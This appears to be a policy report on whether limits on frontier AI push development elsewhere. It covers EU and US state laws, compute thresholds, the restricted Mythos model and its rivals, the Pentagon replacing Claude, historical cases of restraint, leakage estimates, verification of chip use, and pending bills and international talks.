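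GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. (The 68 appears to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 total about 68.) The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data, and it affected images, audio and video more than text. The UK's law is similar to the EU's, but UK regulators explained sooner how it applied and enforced it less aggressively. GovAI calls these attributions tentative because it had to rely on public sources. Companies may also prefer to blame a regulator when a product isn't ready.

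Most of these delays made little difference to who had the best AI. The most notable delay was for Claude 3 Opus, which reached Anthropic's European web app 71 days late while it was the highest-ranked model in the world, though European developers could build on it from the first day. Some consumer products took longer. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Google's AI summaries of search results reached Europe nine months after the United States, and were at first available in only eight EU member states. Apple held back its AI features because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. A spokesman for BEUC, a European consumer organisation, replied that consumers were not missing out if a company could not guarantee that its product was legal.

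GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused any of the delays, but the Act had had little time to cause any. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026, after GovAI's data ended. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), they will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as toys and medical devices. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* adds that existing safety law may replace some of the Act's requirements for such products. Much of what critics expected to drive companies away has therefore not started.

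The best-known threat to leave came in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. The four companies that GovAI studied already have their main headquarters in the United States. Moving to the United States would not have helped a European company much, because the Act covers anyone who sells in the EU, wherever they are based, and a developer can avoid it only by giving up European customers.

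When a company withholds a model from Europe, Europeans use it less, but people elsewhere don't necessarily use it more, so the leakage rate is close to zero. But if the danger comes from the model existing at all, the rule does not reduce the risk, because the company has still built the model and released it elsewhere. GovAI's data also cannot show whether some European founders started their companies in the United States instead, which would be the same slow displacement that studies of carbon prices found in new investment.

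The AI Act could also spread restraint beyond Europe if companies found it cheaper to follow one strict set of rules everywhere. The delays suggest that they often treated Europe as a separate market. Other governments may also copy the law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, similarly puts extra duties on AI used for high-stakes purposes, but Korea might have chosen equally strict rules without the European example.

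As of mid-2026, the most serious recent interruption to Europe's access to AI models came from US export controls, which led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models (discussed below). GovAI found no public release that companies delayed or withheld in Europe in the first five months of the year, before that withdrawal.

### State laws and threats to leave

In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how legislators weakened SB 53 by giving up safety and liability provisions after the technology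 industry lobbied them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters in California. This is only rough evidence that AI rules haven't moved their work, because a company can put a new team or data centre in another state without moving its head office. But moving would achieve little, because New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models that companies offer in New York, even if they develop them elsewhere. The companies would have to give up customers in two of the country's richest states to avoid paperwork they can easily afford.

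AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for frontier models. Restraint appears to be spreading, though New York did not simply copy California. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act before Newsom signed California's SB 53, and its governor signed an amended version of RAISE in December 2025.

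Opponents of state AI laws have also tried to override them at the federal level, which would free every developer from those laws without any having to move. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI regulation. In December, President Trump issued an executive order creating a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court.

Congress tried again in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had drafted a bill together. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. The audit requirement could be stricter than SB 53 in some respects,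 but one safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

California was still working out how to apply its law in November 2026, and its choices could influence AI rules elsewhere, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). One year under a law that mainly requires disclosure is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a law that stopped them from training a model. Companies' threats to leave may still have affected the rules. A company that persuades legislators to weaken a bill has no reason to carry out its threat, so counting only departures would understate how much the prospect of relocation shapes the rules.

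### Thresholds for training compute

Several of these laws apply only to models that took a great deal of computing power to train. The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶, ten times the EU's, and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

Developers could avoid such a rule by staying just below the threshold. An unusual number of models slightly under it would be a sign of this, but companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so there is little evidence. A leading company that stayed below the threshold in 2026 would probably have to give up competing at the frontier. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, already twice the EU's threshold. A smaller company that wants a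 cheap, specialised model could more easily stay below it.

Developers could also put more effort into stages that the rules do not count. California closed one route by including later rounds of training, such as fine-tuning, in its compute total. But the total leaves out the compute that a finished model uses when it works on a task, which can greatly affect how well it performs. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute explains that it limits models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task in one set of hacking tests, to keep the results comparable. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can no longer measure how long a task they can handle. In its simulated attacks on company networks, it allows 100 million tokens and thinks the models would improve further with more.

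A model below the legal threshold could therefore become more dangerous if its user paid for it to run longer. The industry has been moving in this direction for reasons unrelated to the law. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, because additional training of a smaller model was giving better returns. Such a change could take a model below a threshold even if no one was trying to avoid the rule. Showing displacement would require evidence that the threshold changed developers' choices, such as a change in training plans soon after a legislature set it.

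### Models that companies use before release

A company can use a model internally for months before the public can. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. California's law goes further by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are not public.

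Outsiders therefore learn about internal models mainly when companies choose to disclose them. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model had already found thousands of software flaws, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*. AISI later received a newer version and found that it was noticeably better at hacking and completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. So a restricted model can improve a good deal without the company releasing a new product.

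Companies also release some models only to selected customers. GovAI lists Mythos, GPT-Rosalind and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples from early 2026. If a law applied only to public releases, a developer could avoid it by selling a powerful model this way.

Keeping a model internal would be displacement if the company did so because a rule had made releasing it too burdensome. But companies would test models internally before release under any rules, and may keep one private because they lack chips or want to protect a commercial lead. To find cases of displacement, an outsider would need to know when each model first became usable inside the company and why the company waited to release it, and companies seldom disclose either.

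### How quickly rivals matched Mythos

Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview publicly because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, so they could repair their software first. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that in one test the model reproduced known flaws and wrote working attacks on the first attempt 83.1% of the time. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Axios expected other companies to have similar models in six to 18 months.

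OpenAI took one month to offer a rival to Mythos. On 7 May it offered vetted defenders of critical infrastructure GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) quotes a source who rated it roughly on par with Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the ordinary GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the hardest individual tasks in the UK institute's first comparison. The newer version of Mythos was ahead in the simulated network attacks. By late June, both companies had newer models, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

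| Test | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks | Mythos Preview: 68.6% | GPT-5.5: 71.4% |
| Simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Newer Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 attempts | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 attempts |
| Reproducing known software flaws (CyberGym) | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Updated GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% |

OpenAI's previous model had scored 52.4% on the expert-level tasks, so the two companies made a similar jump at nearly the same time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* concludes that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Anthropic led its closest rival by only one month, because that rival had also moved ahead of the trend.

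Anthropic's decision to limit access did not push this work to OpenAI, which must have been developing GPT-5.5 well before April and would have had the model anyway. The decision still delayed wider access to this level of hacking ability, and gave the 50 organisations at least a month to fix flaws before a rival offered something similar. OpenAI also limited its least restricted version to vetted users. It may have been following Anthropic's example or have reached the same view of the danger independently.

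Anthropic itself held back only until 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The US government then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both.

The controls applied to Anthropic but not to OpenAI, which updated GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June without visible objection from the White House. OpenAI also announced wider partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several European countries. A foreign security team that lost access to Mythos could therefore apply for an equally capable American model, so the controls could do little to keep this level of hacking ability from foreigners. The number of customers who switched is not public. Axios could not establish why the government treated the two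 companies differently, though it mentions reports of personality clashes with Anthropic. Anthropic has since released a newer Fable model for general use.

### The Pentagon's replacement of Claude

Anthropic had also refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. This became a problem for the US Department of Defense because Claude was the only leading AI model on its classified networks. Claude worked there inside Maven, a system that helps analysts sort intelligence. The department wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, though it said it did not intend to use it for either purpose Anthropic had ruled out.

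In mid-February 2026 a senior official was confident that Anthropic's rivals would accept the department's terms, but other sources told Axios that the matter was far from settled (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). On 23 February xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems for "all lawful uses", according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*. Four days later President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, 2026). OpenAI reached its own agreement almost immediately.

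It is disputed whether OpenAI agreed to what Anthropic had refused. OpenAI said its contract was safer than Anthropic's, and Altman asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. But Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* points out that his public statement did not rule out fully autonomous weapons. He promised "human responsibility for the use of force", which is close to what Pentagon policy already required. He also said OpenAI's models would run only on cloud networks, which should make them harder to build into weapons.

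More suppliers soon followed. On 1 May eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed agreements to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). At the end of August Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

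Replacing Claude still took more than seven months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster. He was defending his own department's decision, so this is weak evidence about quality. The department missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained Claude, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*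 (2026) reports that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October.

Almost all the work known to have moved was work Anthropic had been willing to do, such as analysing intelligence. It moved because the government cut the company off entirely, so it would be misleading to count all of it as displacement caused by Anthropic's two limits. Other companies accepted broader terms, but the public record does not show that the military has used their models for the two uses Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, though much of the evidence would be classified.

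Anthropic's refusal gave it some leverage because the Pentagon depended on one supplier and needed months to replace it. Michael has since called that dependence a mistake. Several companies are now on the classified networks, so the Pentagon could much more easily replace the next one to refuse a use, unless its rivals also refused.

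## How far the earlier cases apply to frontier AI

No country has yet stopped its companies from training more powerful AI models, so we can only estimate how much work such a limit would move elsewhere by looking at other restrictions, and none is a close match. The table compares them with a hypothetical law in one country that bans training models above a certain size.

| Case | What the rule restricted | Who else could do the work | Cost of moving | Visibility | Legal reach | Outcome |
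|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stem cell funding, 2001–2009 | Money | Many laboratories | Low for a new funder, high for a new country | High | Federal grants | Early delay, then recovery with help from other funders |
| Gene splicing, 1974–1979 | Conduct, then money | A handful of laboratories | Moderate | High among rivals | None, then NIH grants | Pause held; later rules sent a little work abroad |
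| Pathogen licences since 2002 | Conduct | Many foreign laboratories | High | High, with inspections | Everyone in the US | Research grew but cost more |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014–2017 | Money | About a dozen laboratories | High | Moderate | Federal money anywhere | Eleven projects on hold for three years; leakage unknown |
| Gain-of-function ban since 2025 | Money | Few for flu, many for tuberculosis | High | Moderate | Federal money anywhere | About 40 projects stopped; leakage unknown |
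| Mirror bacteria since 2024 | Conduct | A few groups, none close | High | Moderate | Some funders' grants | No known project |
| Biological weapons since 1972 | Conduct | Several states | None, if hidden at home | Very low | Treaty members, without inspections | Huge secret Soviet programme |
| Embryo editing and mitochondrial replacement | Conduct | Many fertility clinics | Low | Low | National laws | One secret trial; clinics abroad sell the replacement |
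| Cryptography exports, to 2000 | Goods and knowledge | Many programmers | Almost none | High for products | US exporters | Roughly four years' delay for foreign browser users |
| AI chip exports since 2022 | Goods | Very few chipmakers | High for factories, low for rented compute | Moderate | Mainly US suppliers | China replaced perhaps three-quarters of the compute it was denied |
| Frontier AI training (hypothetical) | Conduct | About a dozen companies, mostly American or Chinese | High for data centres, low for rented compute | High for buildings, low for what runs in them | One country | Untried |

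The ten cases differ in so many ways that they would fit almost any theory, so they support only a loose pattern. Work moved most readily when someone could take it elsewhere with little effort, as a frozen embryo, a file of source code or an application to another funder. It continued in secret when a powerful state wanted it. Researchers held back most reliably in the 1974 pause and over mirror bacteria, when few people could do the work and they lost little by waiting.

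Like early gene splicing, frontier AI has few producers, but demand for it is far stronger. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 chips that it is barred from buying gives some idea of what developers will pay to get around a rule. Among the earlier cases, only the chip controls combine few producers with demand on this scale, and buyers have often gotten around them.

### Training a model and copying one

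A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but anyone who obtains the weights can run a copy on a tiny fraction of that number. Once a company publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, no government can recall every copy. A rule against sharing weights would therefore be hard to enforce, much as the cryptography controls were.

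Training is easier to restrict. Few companies can do it at the frontier, most of them depend on chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes, and their data centres are hard to hide or move. Fifty thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 35 megawatts before cooling, as much as nearly 30,000 American homes. But a limit on training has to come before the dangerous model exists, because a later limit would stop people from making a better model but not from using the one they had.

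### Technologies that people chose not to build

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that concern about safety or ethics seems to have slowed drastically, in answer to the common view that such technologies will arrive whatever anyone does. For example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Other examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Countries with different cultures often became cautious about the same technologies without signing a treaty.

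Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, has looked for such cases more systematically. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that states and companies have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, including some that people at the time thought inevitable. He has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation.

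Both lists favour cases where restraint succeeded. Grace picked technologies whose progress already looked slow, and Maas looked for delay, restraint and abandonment. Estimating how often restraint works would require a list of all attempts, including failures. Some of the successes are also doubtful. Grace includes biological weapons, which the Soviet Union went on making in secret, and fracking, which boomed in the United States while France banned it. A technology may also stall without any restraint because it doesn't work well enough. Early electric cars, for example, lost to petrol cars at least partly because their batteries were poor.

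A few real cases are enough to refute the claim that restraint is impossible, and the lists provide them. Grace also uses them to argue that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. She points out that Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. That example is a poor guide to AI in 2026, when companies are competing for advanced chips. One of her best examples has also weakened. She described human genetic modification as valuable but barely pursued anywhere, and investors have since put $30 million into a single embryo-editing start-up.

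Some critics thought a slowdown was politically hopeless. Grace quotes one of them, Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. His argument looks less convincing now that members of both US parties are sponsoring AI safety bills, though none has passed. Another objection is that chips and better methods would pile up during a pause, so AI could advance very suddenly afterward. That is a good reason to limit the supply of chips as well as their use.

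### Would a limit in one country hand the lead to rivals?

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". He argued that a ban would give China a strategic advantage and do nothing to eliminate the underlying risks (ITIF, 2026). Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, had argued in February that slowing down would let China write the rules for the next century (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*, 2026). President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

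The Soviet weapons programme supports the first part of Castro's argument, since a rival state carried on after the United States stopped. The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, so a long American halt could easily erase the lead. But Chinese developers learn from American research and train on the answers of American models, so they might progress more slowly with nobody ahead to copy. Then again, chips that American companies no longer needed could end up in China. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

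Castro overstates his case when he says a ban would do nothing about the risks. If American companies are ahead, stopping them delays the first model at each new level of ability, even if China never slows down.

Whether a government should want to win the race also depends on how dangerous winning is. Grace illustrates this with a game between two players, each with ten units of wealth. Building AI costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. But if either player builds AI, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose everything. The table gives the first player's average result.

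| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

With these payoffs, each player does best to match the rival when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Building is better whatever the rival does when the chance is below 45%, and never better when it is above 90%. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%, and at that level of risk both players in this game would race.

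In the game, extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival, and Grace says she made the numbers up. If the chance of disaster is 10% and extinction is more than eight times as bad as defeat, a player whose rival holds back does better to hold back too. People who agree about China can therefore disagree about whether to race because they disagree about the danger. And where the best choice is to match the rival, each side needs some way of knowing what the other is doing.

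### Can control of chips make a limit hold?

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the United States can keep and even extend its lead if it keeps American AI chips out of China (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). His bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, would require licences to export certain chips. Senator Jim Banks has proposed the GAIN AI Act, which is aimed at countries under arms embargoes.

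Mast wants to keep the American lead, not to slow American companies down, but chip controls could still give a domestic limit more time to work, because a rival with less compute should take longer to catch up. The results so far are modest, since China seems to have replaced most, and perhaps all, of the compute it was denied. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) warns that the bill's requirements would probably speed up China's AI ambitions. Huawei's growth is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

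A government has more control over compute at home, where its officials can enter a data centre and its courts can punish the owner. Abroad, it depends on suppliers to know where their chips went. In early December 2026 Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia, told Congress he had not known that anyone was diverting chips to China through Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether he had really "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia sent there, as he had told Bloomberg. If the biggest supplier can lose track of its chips, a limit that relies on compute will need a government register of them.

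### Do limits need to be joint, with inspection?

Roll Call reported that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in a September statement for an urgent agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out the full text of an example treaty, which would delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely. Casar said some people in the technology industry object to a compulsory American pause unless other countries agree to one.

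The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, is the strongest historical evidence for inspection. The Soviet Union could cheat on a vast scale, and the United States could not prove its own compliance. Limits can work without inspections, as they did when biologists held back in 1974 and over mirror bacteria. But those biologists were giving up little, and no government was pressing them to hurry, whereas Trump describes AI as a race.

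A joint limit would not need every country at the start. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together have about 82% of the AI compute sold since 2022. Adding a single large country can cut leakage sharply, as one carbon model found for China. An agreement between the two countries would cover nearly all the developers at the frontier, though developers would be tempted to train in the countries that hold the remaining 18% of compute.

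### A worked example of a training limit

Suppose that in its first year, a US law prohibits training runs that would have used 100 units of compute. American companies might train abroad instead. Foreign developers might use the chips that American companies no longer needed. American companies might also hide runs at home, or split them up to stay below the law's threshold. The figures below are assumptions about how much training would continue in each of these ways.

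| | Law covers US territory only | Law covers US companies everywhere | Same law, plus chip export limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies training abroad | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Foreign developers using freed chips | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Hidden or split runs at home | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Leakage rate (L)** | **0.60** | **0.25** | **0.15** |
| Break-even k (1 ÷ L) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 |

The 40 in the first row is deliberately high. There are about 39 units of AI compute abroad for every 100 in the United States, so to reach 40, American companies would have to use about the same share of foreign data centre capacity for training as they now use in the United States. That would be hard in a single year, although they could build more data centres later.

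Applying the law to American companies' training abroad reduces L by 0.35, and the export limits reduce it by another 0.10. The first measure matters more because of how much training those companies would move abroad under the territorial law. If they would move only 15 units, the two measures would matter equally.

The work that continued might also be more dangerous. Grace discusses an argument by the writer Scott Alexander that pressure to slow down mainly affects the most careful companies and countries, so the reckless ones develop advanced AI first. Under the territorial law, total risk would rise if the displaced training was more than 1.7 times as dangerous as the training it replaced. Under the law with the widest reach, it would have to be nearly seven times as dangerous.

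Where one model is enough to cause harm, as with one published recipe for a pathogen, the length of the delay matters more than the leakage rate. If the United States stopped for two years and China continued seven months behind, the first such model would arrive seven months late. The delay would be about six months if chips freed by the pause made Chinese developers 20% faster, and nearly nine months if they were 20% slower without American models to learn from.

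If China stopped for the same two years, the delay could be two years, provided no third country caught up and no company moved its best project out of reach. Whether China stops therefore affects the delay far more than any plausible change in its speed. A low leakage rate still matters, because a single American company that moved abroad could cut the delay to the time it needed to set up there.

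### What inspectors could detect

Inspectors could find large data centres from satellite pictures, electricity use and chip sales. But from the outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions, just as a Soviet weapons plant could look like a vaccine factory. Inspectors would therefore need to go inside, where they could check the chips against sales records and examine logs of how the owner had used them. Companies and governments would worry about losing their secrets. Inspectors would still have little chance of detecting a copied file of weights, or a researcher who had found a better training method.

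Small hidden clusters are less of a threat than they seem, at least for now, because a large training run would take them years. If each H100 chip runs at about 40% of its top speed, a cluster of 1,000 would need about eight years to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. A cluster of 10,000 would need nine or ten months, and one of 50,000 about two months, but clusters of that size would require a large building.

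Besides counting chips and looking for missing ones, inspectors would have to look for large groups of connected chips, because even a small counting error would leave room for cheating. Chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If inspectors could not account for 5% of them, the missing million would be enough for 20 clusters of 50,000. The example treaty has appendices on locating existing chips, bringing them under monitoring and introducing the agreement in stages. Starting early would help, since smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of chips whose location no inspector knows.

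Cheating would also become easier as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given model halved every year, then after three years 1,000 hidden chips could train it in one year instead of eight. A fixed compute threshold would gradually stop covering dangerous models, so an agreement would need a way to lower it.

### Bills before the US Congress

The four main bills differ greatly in how much displacement they would prevent. Hashim and colleagues compare the first three bills in the table. Sanders and Casar summarise their own bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

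| Bill | Main powers | Main weakness against displacement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Outside evaluation; power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | A company could keep a model for its own use |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside companies; limits on the pace of development | Most measures start after 18 months |
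| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until a regulator has set rules | Rivals abroad can continue until their governments agree to a ban |

All of these bills would apply nationwide, so a company could not avoid them by moving from California to Texas. The original FRONTIER Act was also meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the SAFE AI Act, which Representative Sara Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

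The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three on models that companies do not release. Officials would test a model before anyone used it inside or outside the company, which would remove the advantage of delaying a public release. They could also cap how quickly a company's models improve or how much it puts into developing them, and require human oversight of the research. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but everything else would have to wait 18 months, more than twice the average gap between American and Chinese models.

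Sanders and Casar are the most explicit about displacement. Their bill would punish attempts to get around the ban with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and dissolution for companies. It would also make international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls part of US policy. Wilkins reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) that the new AI department would have complete access to companies' data centres, and that it could deal with the problem of the fixed threshold by changing the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology improved.

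However, companies would argue about whether their models met the bill's definition of superintelligence, which includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, which makes relabelling harder but requires even more judgement. As in the worked example, much would depend on whether the ban applied to American companies abroad.

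AI companies are also trying to shape these rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to change the draft.

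None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have a majority, but Trump can still veto what they pass. Meanwhile, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### International proposals

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before a November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected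 them to keep competing. Sharing test methods could eventually help inspectors agree on what to look for, but neither government has offered to limit training or let the other's inspectors in.

France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. These commitments are so weak that no company has a reason to relocate to avoid them. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a stricter version with the same members would leave out most of the world's compute.

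Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could in principle cover both rivals and the countries that rent compute to them. But Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and the framework would not bind the United States, which has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute, unless it joined.
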